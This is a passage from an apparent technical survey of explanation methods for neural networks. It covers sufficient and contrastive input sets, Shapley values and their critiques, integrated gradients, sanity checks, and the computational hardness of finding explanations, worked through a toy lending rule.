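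The comparison gives ReX an advantage because ReX ranks pixels by their effect in masked images and is then judged on masked images. A more independent test used photographs with black patches that did not change the classification. For ResNet50, 97% of the pixels in ReX's explanations lay outside the patch, compared with 85% for Grad-CAM. Results were mixed on whether the pixels fell within outlines that people had drawn around the object. ReX scored 64% against Grad-CAM's 32% on one collection, and 62% against 67% on another.

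One image can have several explanations. ReX found four for a picture of a starfish. In a picture of a bus, the rear tyre was enough for the prediction, but the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one. Sufficient pixels are therefore not always necessary, because the network may still recognise the starfish with one of the four sets masked. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the term "complete explanation" for a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary.

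Chockler and colleagues defend the assumption that pixels are independent by arguing that covering a cat's ear doesn't change the pixels that show its eye, and that a photograph with something in front of the cat is still a valid image. This is right about causes, since pixels don't act on one another, but the doubt about the ladybug remains because the network can still respond oddly to an image unlike those it was trained on. Chockler and colleagues accept that independence fails for tables of data, where one column can affect another.

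### Input features that affect one another

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) drops the assumption that input features are independent. It combines the network with a structural causal model, a list of equations that determine each input feature from others and from background factors. All the input features are binary.

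In one example, a network rates an applicant's risk of default at 0.66, and the bank treats a score of 0.5 or more as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cash flow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure (debt without collateral). Setting high expenses to "no" lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Setting negative cash flow to "no" isn't enough by itself, because the equations then switch unsecured exposure to "yes" and the risk stays high. If unsecured exposure is also held at "no", the score falls below 0.5, so negative cash flow is also a cause. The only minimal sufficient set is negative cash flow and high expenses together. Someone given only that set could not tell how changing either input could lower the rating.

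Oddly, better cash flow creates unsecured exposure here. This happens because the equation for exposure reverses its usual result for applicants who are exceptions to the rule, and this applicant is one. Such details come from the causal model, not the network, and they affect which causes require other variables to be held fixed.

For each candidate cause, every remaining variable either follows its equation or stays at its actual value. Trying all the combinations soon becomes impossible, so Strobel and colleagues use bound propagation, which leaves some variables undecided and calculates a range that must contain the network's output. If the whole range is at or above 0.5, none of the combinations can change the high-risk rating, so the algorithm discards them all. If the whole range is below 0.5, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, the algorithm tries both options for one undecided variable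 and calculates a new range for each, a method called branch and bound. For high income, the first range was 0.08 to 1.00, which was inconclusive. After two rounds of splitting, all four ranges were at or above 0.5, so high income was not a cause.

On artificial problems, the algorithm found every minimal cause for models with up to 28 variables, taking at most three minutes per model. Each variable can belong to the cause, stay fixed or follow its equation, so a model with 28 variables has 3²⁸, or about 23 trillion, combinations. Of the completed runs, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause and 18.3% had none, so a method that always returns one cause would often mislead.

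Ignoring the dependencies also produced 59% more causes but recovered only a third of the true minimal ones. Most of the sets it found could change the prediction but were larger than necessary, because changing one variable would also have changed others. Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that selects households in the US food-assistance programme for a review of benefit errors. They used a causal model based on the programme's regulations. Without the dependencies, the median number of causes per household rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes were spurious under that model.

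These percentages depend on the causal model being correct. The algorithm is guaranteed to find every cause the equations imply, but it cannot check whether the equations are correct.

### In what sense relevance is causal

Changing an input feature and rerunning the network is an intervention, so "the collateral made a difference" is a causal claim. A sufficient set covers only one outcome and a contrastive set gives only one counterfactual, but together they can meet Woodward's test.

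The claim is only about the input and the output. It is true of both network A and network B, so it would not show an engineer how to remove the collateral requirement from either.

Even this limited causal reading depends on how the other input features get their values. Suppose the bank also records each applicant's postcode, which the network ignores, and everyone in one postcode has a steady income and collateral. If the comparison includes only real applicants who share that postcode, the probability of approval is 1, so the postcode alone is δ-relevant for any δ, even though changing it would never change the network's decision.

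## Relevance as a score for each input: Shapley values and gradients

A set of input features shows which ones mattered for a prediction, but not how much each one mattered or in which direction. For the approved application (1, 1, 1), no minimal sufficient or contrastive set contains the size of the loan, although a large loan can only count against an applicant under Φ. An attribution score can show this because it gives every input feature a positive or negative number. The two main ways to calculate such scores are Shapley values, which compare the outputs for many combinations of input features, and gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as each feature changes.

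### Dividing a prediction among its input features

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a team's profit fairly when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part. In his solution, the members join one at a time, and each receives the change in profit when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining.

For a prediction, the input features are the members. The "profit" v(S) is the average output when the input features in S keep their values and the others vary at random. With n input features, the Shapley value of input feature i is

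Sh(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The factor before the difference is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For Φ at (1, 1, 1), v(S) is the same probability of approval used to determine whether S is δ-relevant. Fixing x1 first, for example, raises this probability from 5/8 to 3/4, so x1 adds 1/8. The table shows how much each input feature adds in each order.

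| Order of joining | Income (x1) | Collateral (x2) | Large loan (x3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | −1/4 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −3/8 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −3/8 |
| Average | 7/24 | 7/24 | −5/24 |

The scores add up to 3/8, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 5/8.

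*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) lists four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination:

- efficiency: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output;
- symmetry: two input features that always make the same difference get the same score;
- null player: an input feature that makes no difference to any set gets zero;
- linearity: if a function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

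This uniqueness is the usual argument for Shapley values, but the properties don't determine which v to use. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) argues that v is the most important choice, and that the properties give little theoretical reason to prefer Shapley's way of averaging when the aim is to explain a model. On this view, the Shapley value is one of many ways to summarise 2ⁿ averages in n numbers.

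The scores for the lending rule depend heavily on v. If 99% of applications are for small loans, the same approval of (1, 1, 1) gives scores of 0.21 for income, 0.21 for collateral and −0.41 for the size of the loan. The size of the loan now has the largest score in absolute value, although neither the rule nor the applicant has changed.

When input features are correlated, the scores also depend on how v treats the features that aren't fixed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes an observational version of v, which averages only over cases that match the fixed values, from an interventional version, which draws the other features without regard to the fixed ones. The choice matters for features that the network ignores, like the postcode that could count as δ-relevant. If the people in one district are exactly those with a steady income, the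 district's interventional score is 0, but its observational score is 11/96, the same as the score for income. The observational score may suit someone asking what an outsider could infer from the district, but not someone asking what the network used.

For text, the problem is choosing a replacement for a missing word. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a language model classified as negative. With random replacements, "confusing" and "fun" were always the most influential words, but the ranks of "plot" and "but" were misleading in most cases.

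### Whether Shapley scores mislead about relevance

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. They call an input feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. By this definition, the size of the loan is irrelevant to the approval of (1, 1, 1), but it has a score of −5/24.

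They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary input features. The left column of percentages gives the share of functions with at least one prediction that has the problem. The right column, calculated from their counts, gives the share of all 1,048,544 predictions that have it.

| Problem | Functions | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
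| An irrelevant input feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1% |
| A relevant input feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant input feature outranks all the others | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The serious errors are much rarer among predictions than among functions, but they also occur outside artificial examples. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) examined two published decision trees, one for diagnosing meningitis and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant input feature had a score further from zero than a relevant one in 19.7% of possible cases for the first tree and 16.8% for the second.

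Defenders can reply that a Shapley value measures how far an input feature pushes the output above or below the average, not whether changing the feature would change the decision. A large loan pushes Φ towards refusal, but income and collateral together outweigh it, so changing it would not affect this approval. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, support this kind of reply. They define several senses in which an input feature can be irrelevant, including statistical, predictive and causal ones, and argue that these correspond to different scientific questions.

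The reply also fits the main example that Marques-Silva and Huang use against Shapley values. Their function outputs 1 if x1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three input features is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), it outputs 0. Here x1 is irrelevant, because changing it alone leaves the output at 0. Yet x1 has the largest score, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. The positive score makes sense as a push toward 1, since the function can output 1 only when x1 is 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reject any argument based on the score's sign because, in their view, x1 plays no part in producing or changing this prediction.

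*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a harder case for defenders of Shapley values. Its function has two binary input features. It outputs 1 whenever x1 is 1. If x1 is 0, it outputs 3/2 when x2 is 1 and −1/2 when x2 is 0. For the input (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output, but x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1/4. x1 scores 0 because fixing it raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 if x2 is still free, but lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if x2 is already fixed, and the two changes cancel out.

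A zero score can therefore result from two opposite effects that cancel, so it does not show that an input feature made no difference. Advocates of Shapley values have sometimes claimed otherwise. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* quotes a 2010 paper by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, which states that an input feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. The null-player axiom guarantees this only for an input feature that makes no difference to any set, and x3 in Φ makes a difference to at least one. The criticism in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* is right about how people often read the scores, but it does not show that the scores are incorrect measures of the quantity they define.

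*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem to the choice of v, not to the Shapley value itself. Létoffé and colleagues therefore set v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient set and to 0 otherwise. For (1, 1, 1), this gives 1/2 to income, 1/2 to collateral and 0 to the size of the loan. For the small loan (1, 1, 0), the size of the loan gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each. A feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. But the scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a large loan counted against the applicant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) adds that no score with this zero property can be tractable, even for very simple classes of classifier.

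Létoffé and colleagues compared their scores with those from the SHAP tool on ten data tables and a set of handwritten digits. For complex models, they checked sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. They rated the agreement between the two methods' top five input features from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 for a small table of iris flowers, 0.37 for census data and 0 for the digits. They conclude that the two methods have essentially no correlation, but this overstates the result for the smaller tables. Even where the rankings differ completely, the comparison doesn't show which method is better, because the two scores measure different things.

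### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of a function lists how fast its output changes as each input feature changes slightly. Gradient saliency uses these rates, ∂f/∂xᵢ, as attribution scores. One backward pass through the network computes all of them, so the method is fast even for large images.

Gradients miss relevant inputs where the output is flat. For the small loan (1, 1, 0), k is 0 in network A and stays at 0 under small changes to the input, so all three gradients are 0. They are also all 0 in network B. Yet each input feature belongs to a minimal sufficient set for this approval.

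Integrated gradients avoid this problem by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input b to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt.

The baseline b stands for the absence of information and is often a black image or a row of zeros. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b). This property is called completeness and corresponds to the efficiency property of Shapley values.

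The line from an all-zero baseline to (1, 1, 1) consists of the points (t, t, t) with t from 0 to 1. On the first half in network A, h is 0 and the output is 1 − x3, so the gradient is (0, 0, −1). On the second half, the output is x1 + x2 − x3, so the gradient is (1, 1, −1). Averaging the two gradients gives scores of (1/2, 1/2, −1). They add up to 0 because the output is 1, meaning approval, for both the baseline and the application.

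In network B, g1 = ρ(x3 − x1) and g2 = ρ(x3 − x2). All three input features are equal along the line, so both neurons receive 0 at every point. The ReLU bends at 0 and has no gradient there, so the software has to follow a convention. If it sets ρ′(0) to 0, as common libraries do, the scores are (0, 0, 0). If it sets ρ′(0) to 1, they are (1, 1, −2). Both sets of scores add up to 0, so completeness doesn't rule out either.

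The two networks agree on all eight possible applications but get different scores. The difference comes from inputs such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), an applicant with half a steady income, half the collateral and half a large loan. Shapley values for Φ use only the eight real applications, so they are the same for both networks. With an all-zero baseline instead of random applicants, the Shapley values are (1/3, 1/3, −2/3).

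A better baseline can remove the disagreement. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0, 1), an applicant who also wants a large loan but has neither income nor collateral. Both networks then give integrated gradients of (1/2, 1/2, 0). Choosing this baseline means asking why the bank approved the original applicant rather than this one. For images, it is much harder to know which baseline matches the question a person has in mind.

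### Testing scores on randomised networks

Nobody knows the correct scores for a large trained network, so researchers test a method's scores indirectly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One test removes the highest-scoring input features and measures how far the prediction falls. Another checks whether the scores add up to the right total, a test that any complete method passes automatically.

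Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that a method for scoring inputs should pass before anyone relies on it. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. Scores that explain what the network has learned should change a great deal. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The relevance scores for this network should differ from those for a network trained on the correct labels.

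Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed the weight test. This method resembles gradient saliency, except that it sets negative values to zero as it works back through each ReLU. Its maps stayed the same when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that outlines shapes in an image.

With integrated gradients, the map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remained partly because the formula multiplies each gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, so the shape of the image appears in the map regardless of what the network computes. A map that picks out the bird is therefore weak evidence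 that the network recognised it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the task. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so that it was known where the scores should be high. On these tasks, guided backpropagation also passed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies the original test to a new image classifier. Passing the test shows that the scores depend on the weights, but not that they depend on them in the right way.

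### An impossibility theorem

People often use scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. An applicant might infer from a positive score for income that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a broad range of models, such inferences may be no better than random guessing. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

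Suppose two banks use models whose only input is income, and both models output 0.2 for the baseline income and 0.5 for the applicant's income. Completeness requires income's score to be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in both. But one model's output may be rising at the applicant's income while the other's is past its peak and falling. The scores would then be equal even though earning slightly more would help the applicant at one bank and hurt them at the other.

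The general proof uses the same idea. Whatever the function's behaviour near the applicant, the function can be changed further away so that the score takes any chosen value. This requires a baseline that includes some inputs outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models large enough to contain the changed functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second requirement.

The theorem treats the use of scores as a statistical test. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when it is absent, both for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

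specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip scores 50% on both. This result does not apply to gradients when the question is about sufficiently small changes, because gradients measure the effect of such changes.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks might behave more regularly. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested how well relevance scores predicted whether raising or lowering an input feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. They determined the correct answers by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing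 on images.

They recommend changing the input and running the network again. For ten input features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a specified kind of sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This takes a lot of computation, but it answers a precise question. The theorem does not affect people who only want to know how much each input contributes to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction.

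### The horse and the source tag

In the best-known success of attribution scores, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues studied an image classifier in 2019 that recognised horses well on a standard test. To see which pixels contributed, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides it among the inputs step by step. For many photographs, the high scores were on a line of text in the corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag, in both the training and test sets, so the classifier's high test accuracy had hidden its reliance on the tag.

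The researchers confirmed the finding by editing images. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the picture as a horse. They named such classifiers after Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The classifier that relied on the tag was an older type of model, and a neural network they examined for comparison did not depend on the tag in the same way. To look for more cases, they automatically grouped the score maps for many images so that a person could inspect a few typical patterns.

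A line of text in a corner is easy to recognise as a mistake once the scores highlight it. In 2022 Adebayo and other colleagues tested whether scores also help people who don't know what to look for. They trained networks to rely on artificial signals, so they knew what the explanations should reveal. The methods they tested, including attribution scores, were ineffective when the user did not know the signal in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some scores also highlighted a signal the network did not use.

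The two findings are compatible. Scores can suggest a hypothesis for an experimenter to test when the shortcut is visible and confined to one place. A map without anything suspicious is much weaker evidence that a network has no shortcut. A blurred background, for example, covers much of the picture, and a map that highlights the background doesn't show that the network relies on the blur.

### Scores for language models

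A language model often uses text it has already written to reach its answer. If asked for 17 × 3 + 4, it may write 51 first and then 55. When the token "55" is explained, "51" may then receive a high relevance score, while the 17 and the 3 in the prompt receive low ones. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) passes the relevance back through the generated text to the prompt. Its graphs connect tokens, whereas Anthropic's attribution graphs connect internal features.

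In the tests, a score did better if perturbing the parts of the prompt it ranked highest changed the model's output more quickly. Passing the credit back improved the results by an average of 11% on two sets of questions and 16% on mathematics problems, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. It did better in all 40 comparisons on the question sets. The improvement is consistent, but it is relative to other scores and does not show how close any of them come to a full account.

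Removing text is also an imperfect test for language models, because they may give the same answer without it. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) scores sentences of the input and tests the scores on biographies. Removing the selected sentences had a limited effect with every method, since the models could still produce plausible text from memory. A sentence can therefore have influenced the output even if removing it changes little.

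*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithful scores. The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a chosen margin, and the model's training must have covered the altered inputs that those interventions produce. The second condition excludes cases like the half-large loan, where a score depends on the network's response to inputs that training did not cover. Developers may therefore have to train a model differently to make its scores trustworthy.

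Researchers have also applied attribution scores to internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the scores of 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of steering, which means changing a feature's activity while the model runs. SHAP and integrated gradients scores correlated with the size of the effects (about 0.26 to 0.28), but not significantly with their direction. The weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal features, correlated with direction at 0.41. These results weaken the defence of Shapley values as a measure of push, at least for internal features, because the sign of a value should distinguish a push for the result from a push against it.

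### Scoring combinations of inputs

Φ approves a large loan only if the applicant has both income and collateral, but separate scores of 7/24 for each do not show that both are needed. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single input features cannot represent some very simple functions when the features are correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

In *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024), Thomas Schnake and colleagues assign scores to logical formulas. Earlier methods could score combinations joined by AND, or by OR. Their framework scores both AND and NOT, where NOT means an input feature is absent. AND and NOT together can express any logical relationship, so the framework can score a statement such as "this word is present and that one is not".

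A calculation for Φ shows what combinations add. On binary inputs,

Φ = 1 − x3 + x1x2x3.

The bank approves an application of all zeros. Relative to this baseline, a large loan contributes −1, and the combination of a large loan, income and collateral contributes +1, which cancels the −1. Shapley values divide the +1 equally among the three inputs, which gives the scores (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) from earlier. These scores no longer show that the +1 requires all three inputs together. The separate contributions preserve this information and nearly amount to the rule itself.

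The drawback is that there are many more candidate formulas. Three binary input features have eight combinations and so allow 256 possible logical rules, and ten features allow more than 10^308. Schnake and colleagues search for the formula with the highest score, so what a person learns also depends on which formulas the search considers.

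## What each kind of explanation costs to compute

Computing an explanation can take far longer than computing the prediction it explains. Execution traces and gradient scores are quick to compute, but the other kinds of explanation require searching through sets of input features or neurons, counting possible inputs, or both. The table gives their worst-case complexity for ReLU networks, using the complexity classes from the suitcase example. For sets and circuits, it gives the complexity of deciding whether one with at most k members exists.

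| Explanation | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Execution trace | one run of the network |
| Gradient scores | one run and one backward pass |
| Smallest contrastive set | NP-hard |
| Smallest sufficient set | Σ2P-hard |
| Smallest δ-relevant set, for δ from 1/2 up to but excluding 1 | NP^PP-complete |
| Exact Shapley values | #P-hard |
| Smallest circuit that keeps the network's output, on one input or on all inputs | NP-hard |

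Bassan, Huang and Katz report that Barceló and colleagues proved the results for contrastive and sufficient sets. Contrastive sets are easier because a single altered input proves that a set is contrastive. Anyone can run the network on that input and see the prediction change. A sufficient set has no such short proof, because the prediction must stay the same for every combination of values of the other input features. Even for a simpler model such as a decision tree, finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, while finding the smallest contrastive set takes polynomial time.

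Wäldchen and colleagues note that exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute in general. This applies to neural networks because a ReLU network can compute any logical formula, and counting the inputs that make a formula true is the standard #P-hard problem. Exact Shapley values would reveal that count. By the efficiency property, they add up to the output at the given input minus the average output, so their sum gives the average and therefore the number of inputs with output 1. For Φ at (1, 1, 1), the total of 3/8 implies an average of 5/8, which means five approvals among eight inputs.

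Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved the results for circuits in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*. One of their proofs starts from another NP-hard problem, finding k people in a crowd who all know one another. They build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair of acquaintances, one input and one output. Such a group exists exactly when some circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons (57 when k is 10) preserves the network's output.

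Finding some circuit is trivial, because the whole network is one, but Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a circuit close to the smallest is intractable. They also prove that looking only for small circuits does not remove the difficulty, though this result relies on an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. The exponential time hypothesis implies that assumption, so the refutation of the hypothesis, announced in October 2026, removes one reason to believe the assumption but does not show that it is false.

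### Searching for a set and counting for each one

Finding a small δ-relevant set is hard because it combines a search with a count. In a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, there are about 10^39 ways to choose 20 pixels, and searching through them accounts for the NP in NP^PP. For each choice, the other 764 pixels can take about 10^230 combinations of values. The PP comes from counting what share of these combinations leave the prediction unchanged.

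Wäldchen and colleagues show that the relevance problem is as hard as anything in NP^PP by starting from a standard problem in that class. The task in that problem is to decide whether some choice of values for a logical formula's first k variables makes it true for more than half of the combinations of values for the rest. In the relevance problem, one can choose only which input features to hold at the values they already have. The proof therefore gives each of the k variables two versions, one with the value 0 in the given input and one with the value 1, so that holding one version amounts to choosing its value for the variable.

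The versions that are not held fixed vary at random, so the two versions of a variable can disagree. When they do, an extra part of the function makes both outputs equally likely. The probability in those cases is exactly one half, so whether the total probability exceeds one half depends only on the cases in which all the versions agree. Later steps of the proof replace one half with δ and allow any input feature to be held fixed.

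Sampling can replace the exact count if we only need to distinguish sets that keep the prediction with probability at least δ from sets that fall short of δ by more than γ. Wäldchen and colleagues show that (2 ln 3)/γ² random inputs, rounded up, then give the right answer at least two thirds of the time. If γ is 5 percentage points, the test takes 879 runs of the network, and repeating it can make the probability of error as small as we like. Sampling replaces only the count for each set, so we still have to search through the sets.

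### Why an approximate answer is no easier

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that even approximating the smallest set is hard, although a somewhat larger set would often be good enough. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set at most d^(1−α) times as large as the smallest, where d is the number of input features and α is any positive number. Listing all d features already gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest, so no such algorithm can guarantee a substantial improvement on that.

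The proof uses satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula F true. From a formula F with n variables, one builds the function

G(u, v) = F(a1, …, an) OR (v1 AND v2 AND … AND vM),

where each variable aᵢ is the AND of q separate copies, uᵢ1 to uᵢq. The prediction to explain is the one for the input in which every u and every v is 1. G outputs 1 for this input because all the v's are 1.

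Holding all the copies of a variable at 1 sets that variable to 1. If the copies vary at random instead, their AND is almost certainly 0. Choosing which copies to hold is therefore nearly the same as choosing an assignment for F.

Let n = 10, δ = 0.9, q = 7 and M = 1,000,001. If some assignment makes F true, fixing the copies of the variables that are 1 in that assignment takes at most 70 input features. Each other variable comes out as 1 by chance with probability 1/128. The output is therefore 1 with probability at least 1 − 10/128, or about 0.92, which is more than δ.

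If no assignment makes F true, G can output 1 only when every v is 1. Fixing a million input features leaves at least one v free, so G outputs 1 with probability at most 1/2. So the smallest 0.9-relevant set has at most 70 members if F can be true and more than a million if it cannot. An algorithm that always found a set at most 14,000 times as large as the smallest one could be used to determine whether F can be true.

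Ten variables are few enough to check directly, but the construction grows only polynomially with n, so the algorithm would also settle formulas with thousands of variables in polynomial time. Making M a large enough power of n widens the gap beyond any factor of the form d^(1−α).

The theorem still holds when γ is greater than zero, so sampling does not remove the difficulty. *Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard* (Macdonald, 2020) gives the corresponding result for the rate-distortion function of a neural network. Approximating that function is NP-hard even for a single limit on the distortion.

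### What worst-case results do not show about trained networks

The function G contains an arbitrary logical formula and an AND of a million inputs that almost never affects the output. Nobody has shown that training produces networks like this. Wäldchen and colleagues note that their theorem rules out an algorithm that succeeds on every network, but that an algorithm might succeed on most of the networks people train.

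Despite the hardness results, a network may have a very small relevant set that no known method is guaranteed to find. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that anything better than a heuristic, a method that often works but has no guarantee, probably requires further restrictions on the problem. One option is to restrict the classifier, as with Merlin–Arthur classifiers, whose training makes their relevant input features easier to check.

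### A global version that is tractable

Bassan, Huang and Katz found that the global version of the question, which averages over all inputs, is much easier. The global sufficiency of a set S of input features is the probability that a random input x gets the same output as a second random input z that agrees with x on S. The table compares this with the local probability for the approved application (1, 1, 1). By symmetry, x2 has the same values as x1.

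| Input features in S | Global sufficiency | Local probability at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17/32 | 5/8 |
| x1 | 9/16 | 3/4 |
| x3 | 13/16 | 1/4 |
| x1, x2 | 5/8 | 1 |
| x1, x3 | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 1 |

Unlike the local value, the global value never falls as S grows. If a share p of a group of inputs have output 1, two random members of the group have the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)². For all eight applications, p is 5/8 and this probability is 17/32. Holding another input feature fixed splits the group into subgroups. Because the expression is convex in p, its average over the subgroups cannot be lower than its value for the whole group.

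This monotonicity makes a simple algorithm work. The algorithm starts with all the input features and repeatedly deletes the one whose removal keeps the value highest, stopping when any further deletion would bring the value below δ. By monotonicity, deleting several of the remaining features together would also bring it below δ, so the result is subset-minimal. For Φ with δ = 0.8, deleting x1 leaves 7/8, and then deleting x2 leaves 13/16. Deleting x3 would leave 17/32, so the algorithm stops at {x3}.

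The same loop can fail for a local explanation. Suppose a function of three binary features outputs 0 if exactly two of them are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1), deleting any one feature lowers the probability of keeping the prediction from 1 to 1/2. With δ = 0.6, the loop therefore stops immediately and returns all three features. Yet the empty set is good enough, because the function outputs 1 for five of its eight inputs, a probability of 0.625.

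If the inputs come from a fixed dataset, the global calculation takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. The computer runs the model once on each row and then compares rows to find the value of each set. The loop evaluates at most n(n + 1)/2 sets for n input features. By contrast, finding a subset-minimal local δ-relevant set is NP-hard for neural networks even on a fixed dataset. For decision trees it is NP-hard even when all inputs are equally likely.

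These results about the global algorithm on a dataset hold without assuming that the input features are independent. Independence matters for the harder task of finding a set close to the smallest possible size. If the features are independent, global sufficiency has increasing returns. For example, adding x1 raises it by 1/32 if nothing else is fixed, by 1/16 if x3 is already fixed, and by 1/8 if x2 and x3 are. The corresponding global measure for contrastive sets has diminishing returns.

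An algorithm that adds the most useful input feature at each step may return a set larger than the smallest one. Bassan, Huang and Katz use these patterns to prove limits on how much larger it can be. For contrastive sets, the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of rows in the dataset. For sufficient sets, the limit is looser and also depends on how sharply the returns increase. For the local versions, no finite limit is possible unless P = NP, even with a single row.

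Independence is a strong assumption for a finite dataset, because a table with exactly independent columns would have to contain every combination of their values. Neighbouring pixels in photographs, for example, are far from independent.

The tractable question also differs from the one an applicant asks. The global algorithm keeps x3, even though a large loan counted against the application (1, 1, 1), so it would be wrong to tell this applicant that the loan was approved because of its size. The global answer would be more useful to a regulator who wants to know what the bank's decisions mostly depend on.

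The choice of δ and dataset can make even the global answer uninformative. Bassan, Huang and Katz note that at δ = 1 there is exactly one subset-minimal set, and it contains every input feature that ever makes a difference. For Φ, that set contains all three features. A finite collection of photographs causes the same problem for global sets as for local ones, because a few dozen pixels that distinguish every photograph from the others have a global sufficiency of 1, whatever those pixels show.

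### How solvers prove that a set is sufficient

To check whether a set of inputs is locally sufficient, researchers use neural network verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that no input in a given range changes the prediction. The simplest verifiers use bound propagation, which runs the network on ranges instead of numbers. If we hold x1 and x2 at 1 in network A and let x3 vary from 0 to 1, then h is 1, x3 − h lies between −1 and 0, and k is 0. The output is therefore always 1, so a single pass proves that {x1, x2} is sufficient.

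If x2 varies instead, h and the output both range from 0 to 1. This range doesn't settle whether the prediction can change, so the verifier searches for an input that changes it, such as x2 = 0. If it finds none, it can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into two cases, according to whether a certain neuron is active. Each further split can double the work, so a single query can take exponential time.

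*VeriX* (2022) uses such a verifier in the deletion procedure for sufficient sets, with one query per input feature. According to Kolárik and colleagues, checking the least important features first usually makes the procedure faster and the sets smaller. VeriX+, the successor to VeriX from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), uses binary search to test many features together. Both methods let the free pixels vary only within a small distance ε of their original values.

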